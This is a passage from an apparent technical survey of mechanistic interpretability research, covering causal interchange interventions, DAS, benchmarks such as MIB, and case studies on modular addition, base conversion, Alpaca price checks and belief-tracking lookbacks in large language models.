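On an ordinary clock face, the extra factor is 0.97 for 12 + 1 and 0.26 for 10 + 3. Pizza would therefore give the same correct answer almost four times as high a score for 12 + 1 as for 10 + 3, while Clock would score both equally.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. When they restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. With a single circle, this network got only 32.8% of sums right because it failed on inputs that were nearly opposite. With three circles it reached 91.4%, since inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network's embeddings also contained three more circles,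 positioned so that they could have compensated for the weaknesses of the main three, but the network made little use of them. On their own they gave 16.7% accuracy, while the main three gave 99.7%.

Causal tests can easily miss this kind of difference because both algorithms end up with the sine and cosine of the summed angle. A researcher who found where either network holds *a* + *b* and swapped that value between runs would get the predicted answer, and could reasonably report a high IIA for "the network computes the sum and then reads off the answer". That description is true of both networks, but it leaves out how each one computes the sum, which is the only difference between them.

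Which algorithm a network learns also depends on details unrelated to the task. As Zhong and colleagues gradually turned on input-dependent attention or changed the network's width, networks switched abruptly between Clock and Pizza. Some ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel, and others used algorithms that involved no circles at all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes another difference from earlier work, in that simple networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. The paper looks for a more abstract algorithm that all these networks share. There may well be one, but a more abstract description gives less detail about what happens at each layer of any particular network.

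### Intermediates that the output does not read

Modular addition takes only one transformer layer, so it can't show whether a deeper network works through an algorithm in stages. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a task for which the textbook method has four stages, and trained 10-layer transformers that had plenty of room to carry them out in order. The network receives a number *N* below 1,000, a base *B* from 2 to 30 and a digit position *D*. It has to give the digit at that position when *N* is written in base *B*:

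$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For example, 255 is written as 377 in base 8, so its digit at position 1 is 7, where position 0 is the last digit. The textbook method finds this digit by raising 8 to the power 1, dividing 255 by the result to get 31.875, rounding down to 31, and taking the remainder after dividing 31 by 8, which is 7.

Darade and Thorat trained three networks from different random starting weights. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases held out from training. Darade and Thorat wanted to know whether the networks did the task in the four textbook stages.

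Probes suggested that they did. Darade and Thorat measured the probes' success with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. At the token that gives the digit position, a probe could read $B^D$ perfectly at the start of the network ($R^2$ = 1.00) and the quotient $N/B^D$, rounded or not, almost perfectly two layers later (0.96). The final answer was easiest to read in the last layer, at the output positions (0.94). The quantities appeared in roughly the right order and in plausible places. Predicting them directly from *N*, *B* and *D* gave an $R^2$ of at most 0.50, so they weren't just simple functions of the inputs.

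One control gave reason for caution, because some of the intermediate quantities were nearly as readable in the same networks before any training. For $B^D$, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score, but for the quotient it never closed more than about a third of the gap.

In their first causal test, Darade and Thorat blocked the output positions from reading the digit-position token at different depths. Blocking this route from layer 4 to the last layer had almost no effect, with accuracy still at 99.75%, but blocking it from layer 1 onwards cut accuracy to 35%. So the output relied mostly on what the digit-position token held in the very early layers.

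They then tested what kind of information the route carried. They ran the network on a source prompt but let the output positions read the digit-position token from a different prompt, the donor. (In the terms used so far, the source prompt is the base input and the donor is the source input.) Each donor had a different answer from the source prompt and differed from it in only one of the three inputs. If the route carried the quotient, a donor with a different number or base should have changed the output.

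| Donor differs in | Output matches the original prompt | Output matches the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Number *N* | 100% | 0% |
| Base *B* | 100% | 0% |
| Digit position *D* | 0% | 99.84% |

Of the information the route carried, only the digit position affected the answer. A probe could read the quotient at that token with an $R^2$ of 0.96, but the quotient there did not affect the output.

The quotient could still have reached the output by some other path. To look for one, Darade and Thorat removed as many attention connections as they could while keeping most of the accuracy. The remaining circuits used about a fifth of the connections, counting each layer separately, and got 93.4% of answers right. In all three networks, *N*, *B* and *D* travelled to the output positions along mostly separate routes and came together only there. The three circuits shared 17 of the 18 routes found in any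 of them.

The training setup may explain this result. Darade and Thorat shuffled the order of the three inputs during training, and a token in this kind of transformer can receive information only from the tokens before it. In four of the six possible orders, the digit position comes before the number, the base or both, so its token can't hold the quotient. A method that works for every order has to compute the quotient at the output positions, which come after all three inputs. If this is right, a network trained on a single fixed order might use the textbook stages, and testing this would take little compute.

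Darade and Thorat rule out the account that the probe results seemed to support. The networks may still compute the quotient at the output positions, and Darade and Thorat say they haven't worked out what happens there. The result is a useful warning for work on large models, because the account failed even though the candidate algorithm was exact, the probes were accurate, and the quantities appeared in about the right order of depth.

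### Networks built around an algorithm

In the experiments described so far, researchers had to discover the algorithm after training. They can instead put a known algorithm into the network, then check whether an interpretability method finds it.

The most direct way to get a model whose algorithm is known is to generate its weights from a program. In *Tracr*, Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind describe a compiler for this, which they released in 2023. A user writes a short program in a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do, and Tracr converts it into the weights of a working transformer. For example, a program might compute what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. In the compiled network, an MLP marks each x, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. Every variable has a known location, and the network computes nothing else.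 Compiled networks are therefore ideal test cases for methods meant to find algorithms, but rather easy ones, because they keep each variable in its own coordinates and trained networks usually don't.

Interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022 in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, produces more natural weights. It uses the same swaps as DAS, which learns where to make them in a network with fixed weights. Here, researchers choose the places in advance and adjust the weights until swaps there have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues note that the objective reaches its minimum when the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment.

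The original training method doesn't stop other parts of the network from also influencing the output. *InterpBench* (Gupta and colleagues, 2024), a collection of small transformers with known circuits, addresses this by adding a penalty during training whenever a component outside the intended circuit affects the output. The resulting networks follow the chosen algorithm, but their weights look more like those of an ordinary trained network, which makes them a harder and fairer test. Gupta and colleagues used them to compare automatic methods for finding circuits.

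Networks that researchers design to contain a known algorithm can show that a method recovers an algorithm when one is present, but not that ordinary training produces such algorithms.

In OpenAI's November 2025 paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They didn't choose the algorithm, but they made it much harder for the network to spread a computation over thousands of parts. They then picked simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and removed everything the model didn't need for the task. The remaining circuit was often small enough for a person to follow. In the quotation-mark circuit, an early layer detects the opening mark and whether it is single or double,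 and a later attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

Making the weights sparser makes the circuits easier to understand but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than current large language models have.

The same paper tries to connect sparse models to ordinary dense ones. It trains a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, along with maps that translate between their internal states at each layer. A researcher can then change an understandable variable in the sparse model, translate the change, and see whether the dense model responds as expected. The early results were encouraging, though OpenAI describes them as preliminary. This is one of the few attempts to carry a small, readable circuit directly over to a model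 that wasn't designed to be readable. But because the maps are learned, some of the match could come from the training, as with DAS.

### Why these experiments are tractable

When a task is small enough, researchers can list all the inputs. Nanda and colleagues could examine their network's output on all 12,769 sums, which left no untested inputs where their explanation might fail. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts.

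These experiments also have good candidate algorithms to start from, which matters even within arithmetic. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that exact analysis is harder for modular operations other than addition, because not all of them have a known closed-form method. It instead uses general measures, such as how few frequencies dominate the weights. Most things that people want to understand about language models, such as how a model computes whether to refuse a request, have no textbook method.

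Searching a small model also takes little compute. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that looking for an alignment can take a lot of compute because there are so many mappings to test. DAS speeds up the search, but its rotation matrix still grows with the square of the network's width. The matrix has 256 entries for a layer of 16 neurons and 67 million for a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions, as in Meta's Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Even with BERT, Geiger and colleagues searched only one token position because a rotation covering all of them would have been too large.

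Small models also take little compute to retrain. Darade and Thorat could train three networks, compare their circuits, and probe the same networks before training. Zhong and colleagues could vary one setting and see how the algorithm changed. Retraining a frontier language model three times to check whether a circuit reappears is impractical.

Finally, small networks are usually trained on only one task. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five frequencies, the network performed better, because the rest was mostly left over from memorizing. In a large language model, the rest includes grammar, facts, other languages and thousands of other skills that use the same weights. Removing them to isolate one computation would damage the model in ways unrelated to the hypothesis.

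Even with these advantages, the work is slow. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models would need automated methods. Three years later, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still investigated exactly how trained two-layer networks use their circular features to add, and why those features emerge reliably from random starting weights.

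## Tests of single variables at single layers in large models

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), from the year DAS appeared, Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. Alpaca has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. As far as Wu and colleagues knew, this was the first use of DAS on a general-purpose language model with billions of weights. Earlier work had tested only small models trained for one task.

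### A price check in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues needed a task that involved an intermediate step and that the model did well. They tried mathematics, logic, coding and question answering on several models with up to about 30 billion parameters, but mostly failed to find anything the models could do well. They settled on a task in which the prompt gives Alpaca a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and the price of an item. Alpaca has to say yes if the item costs an amount within the range, and no otherwise. It got 85% of these right when the two bounds were between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart.

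They wrote down four algorithms that would solve the task perfectly and searched for the intermediate variables of each.

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether the price is below the upper bound | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
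| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds, stored together | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

One of their examples shows a successful swap. The base has a price of 1.50 and a range of 2.50 to 7.50, and the source has a price of 9.50 and a range of 3.50 to 8.50. Both prices are outside their ranges, so both answers are no. But the source's price is above its lower bound and the base's price is below its upper bound, so copying the value of "above the lower bound" from source to base should change the base's answer to yes.

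The two boundary algorithms scored slightly higher than Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85, which can happen when a swap leaves the network in a better state than its own. The other two algorithms did worse, scoring between two-fifths and half of the way from their random baseline to 0.85.

With 4,096 dimensions, there are thousands of possible subspace sizes to try, so the study introduced Boundless DAS, the variant mentioned earlier that learns the size. It gives each rotated coordinate *i* a weight between 0 and 1:

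$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned boundaries. Coordinates well inside the boundaries get a weight near 1 and take their values from the source, while those well outside keep their base values. The number $\beta$ starts at 50, which makes the boundaries very blurred, and shrinks to 0.1 during training, so that each coordinate ends up either almost entirely replaced or almost unchanged.

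In successful searches, each variable took up 5 to 10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. That is a lot for a variable with two values, which a single direction could hold. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) is one of some later studies that allow only one direction per variable, which it learns in the residual stream. A wide subspace has more room for other information, and Wu and colleagues don't report a test like the one that split BERT's "entailment" variable into the identities of two words.

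### Transfer tests and a random model

Wu and colleagues then checked whether the alignments held up on prompts that the search had not used.

- They trained a rotation for the left-boundary algorithm with the range fixed at 5.49 to 8.49, then tested it on 2.51 to 5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the old range and 0.95 on the new one.
- They put one of 20 irrelevant sentences, such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap", in front of the prompt. The best IIA for the two-boundary algorithm was 0.83, against 0.86 before.
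- They changed the required answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". The best IIA was again 0.83. The alignment got worse mainly in the top layers at the last token, where Alpaca seems to combine the variable with the words of the answer.

Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 prompts that Alpaca gets wrong. The best IIA fell to 0.71, but mostly the same places scored well as before (a correlation of 0.84). They think Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer.

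The transfer tests were essential for interpreting the scores. When Wu and colleagues ran the same search on the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights, which can't do the task, they found alignments with an IIA of up to 69%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. They could even find a subspace that pushed the random model towards the words "dog" and "give". But the random model's IIA fell to 0% on every transfer test, and also when they applied the rotation to a second model with different random weights. Alpaca's alignments held up on the transfer tests, which is much better evidence than the 0.90 alone. The evidence would be stronger still if the control had included deeper layers, particularly layer 10, where Alpaca's alignment was strong.

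### What the Alpaca study left untested

Wu and colleagues searched 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers (every fifth one, starting at layer 0) and fitted a separate 4,096 by 4,096 rotation at each combination of layer and token. IIA was high around layer 10, a token or two after the price. It dropped over the next four tokens and was high again at the last token in later layers. The researchers concluded from this pattern that Alpaca finishes the boundary checks just after the price and later copies the results to the last token.

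The model may well copy the value from the first place to the second, but no experiment tested this. A recursive interchange intervention could test it directly by changing the variable at the first place and checking the state at the last token. The heatmap shows that changing each place affects the output, but not whether the second place gets its value from the first or from a separate calculation.

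The algorithm also limits what the study could show, because its two boundary checks run in parallel, as *left* and *right* do in hierarchical equality, so there is no chain of intermediate steps to follow. Each intervention used a single source, so the study didn't test swaps that take the two checks from different sources.

The low scores count against the rivals only at the places searched. The search covered the tokens from the price onwards, plus one token before it as a control. The bounds come earlier in the prompt, so if Alpaca computed the midpoint while reading the instruction and stored it there, the search would have missed it.

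### How much each search costs

Each search took about an hour and a half on one A100, a data-center processor, and the whole study used 16 of them for about two weeks. That is enough time for around 3,600 searches, all for variants of one question about prices. Searching every layer would have taken over four times as much computing time. An algorithm with several steps would multiply the work again, because each variable has to be located separately.

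Model size alone doesn't rule the method out. Wu and colleagues calculated that for BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and 14,336 dimensions, a rotation for one token would have 205 million entries and still fit on one processor. But they couldn't search several tokens jointly, even in Alpaca, where ten tokens together have 40,960 dimensions and the rotation would have more than 1.6 billion entries. A variable spread over a phrase is therefore much harder to find than one at a single token.

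Later work has made parts of the search for a single variable easier, though someone must still decide beforehand what the variable is. A single direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream takes 4,096 numbers to describe, instead of the 16.8 million in a full rotation. Another method trains a second network to choose the token positions. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) still lists the manual search over subspace sizes as a drawback of standard DAS.

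### A benchmark for finding variables

The Alpaca study used its own task and points of comparison, so its scores are hard to compare with those of other studies. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, provides shared tasks, models and pairs of inputs. One half of the benchmark concerns circuits. The other half tests how well a method can find a stated variable in GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion), although not every task uses every model. It drops any example that the model gets wrong, so the scores cover only correct behavior.

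Two of the tasks are multiple-choice. In one, the prompt contains the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and in the other, ARC, the questions come from grade-school science tests. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the correct option, then looks up the letter at that position. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, give an example that separates the two variables. Suppose the base question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer A, the base's fourth label, while swapping in the source's answer letter should make it answer D.

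The addition task tests whether the model represents the carry used in school arithmetic. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1. Replacing it with the carry of 0 from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, concerns facts about cities. A model's state at the word "Paris" might contain the city's country, continent and language. RAVEL tests whether a method can change one of these without changing the others. After a swap of the continent, for example, the model should complete "Paris is on the continent of" with a new answer but answer a question about the language as before.

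The benchmark compares DAS with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers often use to break a model's state into understandable parts. An SAE is a network that learns, without any hypothesis about the task, to rebuild each state from a small number of active features chosen from a very large set. Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to pick out the SAE features most useful for each variable, and trained the same kind of mask on the plain coordinates of the state. The scores below are IIA percentages for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in parentheses.

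| Task and variable | DAS | Plain coordinates | SAE features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Multiple choice: answer letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| ARC: position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| ARC: answer letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Addition: carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
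| RAVEL: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| RAVEL: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| RAVEL: language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

DAS has the highest average in every row. This didn't surprise Mueller and colleagues, because DAS builds directions for the variable being tested, while the other methods choose from existing parts. The poor result for SAEs is more informative. Plain coordinates beat SAE features on every average in the table with the same kind of mask and the same supervision, so SAE features didn't make these variables easier to isolate.

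Muratore and Mathis later found that a random subspace scores 33% for the position, so 77% is well above chance. The RAVEL scores are less impressive than they look, because half of the prompts ask about a different attribute from the one being swapped, and the answers to those should stay the same. A subspace that did nothing would therefore score at least 50%. If DAS left all of those answers unchanged, its best score, 70% for language, would mean that only about 40% of the swaps worked on the prompts that ask about the swapped attribute.

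High scores for the answer letter are also not very informative, because the letter is the algorithm's output. Swapping the whole state late in the network transfers the finished answer along with everything else, so even this crude method reaches 100% at its best layer. The position is therefore the only intermediate variable in the multiple-choice tasks. The benchmark's algorithm looks up the position from the question, so a perfect score for the position wouldn't explain how Llama-3.1 computes the answer to a science question.

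The carry was the clearest failure. Gemma-2 scored 31% with DAS, against 26% for a random subspace in Muratore and Mathis's tests, and Llama-3.1's 54% is only weak evidence of success. (Muratore and Mathis note that these addition scores differ between versions of the benchmark paper. The scores here match the latest version, which they could reproduce.) Mueller and colleagues suggest that the two models differ because a two-digit number is one token in Llama-3.1 and two tokens in Gemma-2. The models may have no carry variable, or they may store it in a form that linear maps can't find. Given the failure of the textbook stages in the base-conversion networks, the first explanation seems at least as likely as the second.

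The benchmark also includes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". The variables are the repeated name and its position, and the score is the error in predicting how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". DAS had errors of 2.08 for the name and 2.20 for the position, compared with 2.82 and 2.45 for swapping the outputs of whole attention heads. This search covered only four heads that an earlier study had identified.

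### Gains from non-linear methods

A 2025 competition invited other teams to beat these scores. Only one team entered the part on variables, submitting two extensions of DAS (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One extension passes the rotated coordinates through a non-linear squashing function, and the other adds a small neural network during training.

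On RAVEL with Llama-3.1, the simpler method raised the average from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. Gains on multiple choice were small; the version with the small network raised the position score for Llama-3.1 from 77 to 81. On addition, the simpler method scored 53, a point below ordinary DAS, and the team didn't enter the version with the small network.

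Arad and colleagues call the gains significant but want more controls, because a flexible enough map can compute a variable that the model never uses. The simpler method did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring. The failure on addition is also weak evidence against the idea that the carry was present in a slightly non-linear form.

### Writing the algorithm before studying the model

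DAS requires an expected answer for every swap. In practice an algorithm supplies those answers, so the researcher has to write it before finding out how the model works. This is easy for a price check, but nobody can write a short program that answers ARC's science questions, and even for simple tasks the true algorithm may be one that nobody thought of. Wu and colleagues list this among their study's limits and say that many more algorithms than the four they tested would solve the price task.

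One remedy is to get the hypothesis from the model's behavior. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses a separate analysis to identify candidate variables, based on differences between the numbers and between the units, and then tests them with DAS. Two other recent methods change the test.

### Sorting inputs by where an explanation works

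An IIA of 0.78 could mean that an explanation is slightly wrong everywhere or completely right for most inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate these cases. They try the swap in both directions between every pair of inputs that the model answers correctly, and draw a graph that joins two inputs with a line if both swaps give the predicted answer. They look for large groups in which at least 98% of the possible lines are present. Inside such a group the explanation works almost perfectly, and what its inputs have in common may show what the explanation is missing. They also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

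They first tried this on GPT-2 Small, after training it to compute a logical formula from six symbols:

$$o_5 = (o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$$

Each of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ compares two of the symbols, and the model was given only the symbols and the final answers. Li and colleagues started with a deliberately poor hypothesis that contained only the final answer, $o_5$. DAS found a place in layer 7 that seemed to hold $o_5$, with an IIA of 0.78. Sorting the inputs produced one group in which $o_1 \land o_2$ was always false and another in which it was always true. When $o_1 \land o_2$ is false, the answer equals $o_3$, so a place that holds only $o_3$ looks as if it holds the answer.

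The score fits this account. If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, a place that holds only $o_3$ should match the predictions for $o_5$ on about 81% of random input pairs. It matches whenever the source's $o_3$ is true, and otherwise only when $o_1 \land o_2$ has the same value in both inputs.

Li and colleagues then added $o_4 = o_1 \land o_2$ to the hypothesis. DAS found this variable almost perfectly at a later token in layer 7 and found a weaker signal in layer 5. Sorting the inputs again for the weaker signal revealed $o_1$. This supports the formula above over the equivalent $(o_1 \lor o_3) \land (o_2 \lor o_3)$, which never computes $o_1 \land o_2$. The result is impressive because the method started with only the output, but the researchers knew the formula and so could recognize what the groups had in common. That would be much harder in a task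 with no known answer.

The second test used Gemma-2 with prompts that list ten people, each filling a container with a liquid, and then ask who filled one of the containers. The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the right sentence in the list and uses it to retrieve the name. This is one of several mechanisms that models use to link such items. Only 24% of pairs passed. Those that passed were mostly questions about the first three sentences and the last one, while questions about the middle six mostly failed. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by inspecting each position by hand. A classifier using SAE features could pick out new inputs on which the hypothesis had an IIA of 98%. So SAE features can help predict where an explanation holds, even though intervening on them worked poorly.

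The third test examined how Llama-3.1 represents the language of cities in RAVEL. Li and colleagues used a version of DAS that trains a subspace to change the language while leaving five other attributes unchanged. The subspace's IIA on new examples was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs passed in both directions. Sorting produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, and a remainder in which almost no interventions succeeded.

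Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace captures a few broad language groups and has lost the finer distinctions. But the groups may mainly show which languages have the most cities in the dataset. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so even a subspace with no effect would get nearly 100% within that group. The Gemma-2 result doesn't have this problem, because its successful group includes several positions, and swaps between them have to change the answer.

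The method makes a partial explanation more useful by showing where it applies, which meets part of the seventh requirement. It still needs a task and a first hypothesis, and Li and colleagues say that most of their hypotheses had a single variable. They expect large successful groups to be harder to find when several variables interact, because small errors add up.

### Replacing the algorithm with a list of answers

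IIA compares only outputs, so Muratore and Mathis ask the researcher to state directly what answer to expect after a swap. The researcher lists the possible answers for each prompt and gives a rule for how a swap should change the choice among them. When the variable is the position in a multiple-choice question, the list is the four labels in order, and the rule is that the base takes on the source's position. The researcher doesn't need to know which option is correct.

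The model supplies the rest. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the *i*-th answer on the list, its "reading" of the variable is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}$$

Suppose the model gives 70% probability to the label C and 5% to each of the labels X, P and A. These four labels cover 85% of the model's probability, and C, in the second position, gets 0.70/0.85, or about 82%, of that. The method then learns a subspace that gives the base the source's reading when swapped. For RAVEL, the rule changes the reading only if the prompt asks about the swapped attribute.

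On the two multiple-choice tasks and addition, the best-layer scores matched or beat the published DAS scores in all but two cases, where they were about a point lower. Part of the advantage came from more data and longer training. When these were the same for both methods, they did about equally well. On RAVEL the new method did worse than DAS, because the models spread their probability more thinly over the possible answers.

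The method can also track a model's mistakes. On ARC, Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on Gemma-2's own readings and another on the correct answers, then swapped in states from questions that the model gets wrong. The base run took on the model's wrong answer in 86% of cases with the first subspace and 72% with the second. This helps anyone who wants to explain a model's failures, which the benchmark leaves out.

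This method only partly removes the need to start with an algorithm. For the carry, the researcher has to list the sum with and without it, which already requires solving the problem. An abstract variable may not have a short list of answers. A researcher who never writes an algorithm also has no intermediate steps to test. The method can show where a model stores the position of the correct option, but not how the model worked out that position.

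Muratore and Mathis also tested subspaces trained on questions with letter labels on questions with digit labels. Swapping a state from a digit-labelled question into a letter-labelled one moved the answer to the predicted position in 92 to 96% of cases. In the other direction, only 45 to 49% of swaps worked, even though the model answers 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. The subspace evidently holds the position for both kinds of question, but with digit labels the model also seems to rely on something else. DAS gave the same pattern, which a test that used only letters would have missed.

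## Tests of multi-step algorithms through the depth of large models

The searches described so far located variables in large models but did not test the links between steps. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in following several steps. It sets out an algorithm with two retrieval steps for short stories about what people believe, and looks for the algorithm's parts in models with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

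### Stories about who believes what

In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does, so Carla believes the cup holds coffee and has no belief about what the bottle holds. The prompt includes a question about what one of them believes a container holds and an instruction to answer "unknown" if that person has no belief about it.

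Psychologists use similar stories to test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. Existing versions for language models were hard to use for causal tests, because changing one detail often made the rest of the story incoherent. Prakash and colleagues therefore built their own set of stories from four templates, 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents, any of which they could change independently. Of the 15 models they tried, only Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct got more than 80% right both in stories like this one and in stories where one character can watch the other.

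The proposed algorithm for the basic stories works as follows.

1. Label each character, container and drink by its order of appearance, first or second.
2. At each drink's token, store the labels of its character and container along with the drink's own label.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copy their labels (second, second) to the last token of the prompt.
4. Find the drink token whose stored character and container labels match, and fetch that drink's label ("second drink").
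5. Find the drink with that label, and fetch the word itself ("coffee").

Steps 4 and 5 use the same operation, which Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a label. It stores one, the address, at an earlier token beside some useful information, and the other, the pointer, at a later token. An attention head at the later token compares the pointer with the addresses at earlier tokens and retrieves the information beside the best match. A language model could plausibly learn this operation because it processes the story before the question, when any fact might matter later, and storing labels for later lookup takes less computation than preparing an answer to every possible question.

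The algorithm is narrower than the phrase "tracking beliefs" suggests. When the characters can't see each other, answering correctly amounts to looking up a pair, such as Carla and the cup. The published pseudocode also has no line for pairs that don't match, such as Carla and the bottle, so it doesn't explain how the model arrives at "unknown".

### A swap that gives a third answer

The most convincing test concerns the last step. If the base story is the one above and the question is what Carla believes the cup holds, the answer is "coffee". In the source story, Carla comes first and the drinks are different, so she fills the cup with tea and the answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers replace the whole vector at the last token of the base run with the one from the source run, and repeat this at every layer.

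If the last token already holds the answer, the output should change to "tea". If it holds only the label of the right drink, the output should be "beer", because the source run's label is "first drink" and the first drink in the base story is beer. That answer is wrong for both stories.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, swaps between layers 34 and 52 gave "beer", and swaps after layer 56 gave "tea". The model apparently uses the label to fetch the word between layers 52 and 56. The "tea" result held in all 80 cases tested, but a late whole-vector swap shows little on its own. The "beer" result is much more informative because it can't come from copying the source's answer or leaving the base's answer unchanged.

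The "beer" result also counts against two other explanations. If the last token held Carla's name and the model used it to search the base story, the answer would stay "coffee". If the token held a pointer to the word "tea", the search would fail because "tea" doesn't appear in the base story.

### The earlier steps

To find where the model stores the labels beside the drinks, Prakash and colleagues used a source story with the same words as the base story but with its two sentences swapped. They replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" in the base run with the vectors at the same words in the source run. Because the words are the same, only information about order and context can change the answer. The vector at "beer" now carries the labels of the second character, container and drink, so the model should answer "beer" when asked about Carla and the cup. The replacement worked best in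 layers 33 to 38.

The algorithm seems to predict a longer range of layers. The model still has to find the drink by its label between layers 52 and 56, and the swap replaces that label too, so the swap should keep working until then. One possible explanation is that the model has copied the labels to other tokens by layer 38, a detail the algorithm leaves out.

Two more experiments tested where the labels come from. The researchers swapped the vectors at the characters' names and the containers, which should make Carla the first character instead of the second. Under the algorithm, this changes both copies of her label, the address at the drink and the pointer at the question. The two copies still match, so the answer should stay "coffee". But if the researchers also hold the drink tokens at their original values, only the pointer changes, and it should lead to "beer". Both predictions held,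 the second for swaps in layers 20 to 34.

The results for the 70-billion-parameter model fit together in a plausible order:

| Layers | Place | What it appears to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Names and containers in the story | Their order labels |
| 33–38 | Drink tokens | The labels of the character, container and drink |
| By 34 | Last token, by way of the question | The labels of the character and container asked about |
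| 34–52 | Last token | The label of the right drink |
| After 56 | Last token | The drink itself |

Most of these tests swapped whole vectors, so Prakash and colleagues also looked for smaller subspaces in the 70-billion-parameter model. They found the main directions in the vectors from 500 examples, then trained a mask on 80 pairs of stories to choose the useful ones, with another 80 pairs for validation. DAS learns a rotation instead. Swapping only the chosen subspaces gave similar results to swapping the whole vectors, for both the label and the drink at the last token.

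Whole-vector swaps also take little compute, because they don't require training. The experiments on the 70-billion-parameter model ran on two A100 processors, whereas the Alpaca price study used 16 for a model a tenth of the size.

### When one character can watch the other

Other stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which means Bob should know what the cup holds. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a third lookback for these stories. The model creates a label for the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use the label to retrieve information about the observed character.

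They changed the base story from one where Bob can't see Carla to one where he can, and tested three kinds of swap:

- Swapping only the visibility sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23.
- Swapping only the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31.
- Swapping both changed it from layer 10 onwards, with no gap.

The researchers attribute the gap between layers 24 and 31 to the two copies of the label. If only one copy is changed, the two no longer match and the lookup fails. But the same gap would appear if several layers each moved part of the information from the sentence to the question, because halfway through the transfer neither place alone would hold enough to change the answer. This test has no answer like "beer" that only the label explanation predicts.

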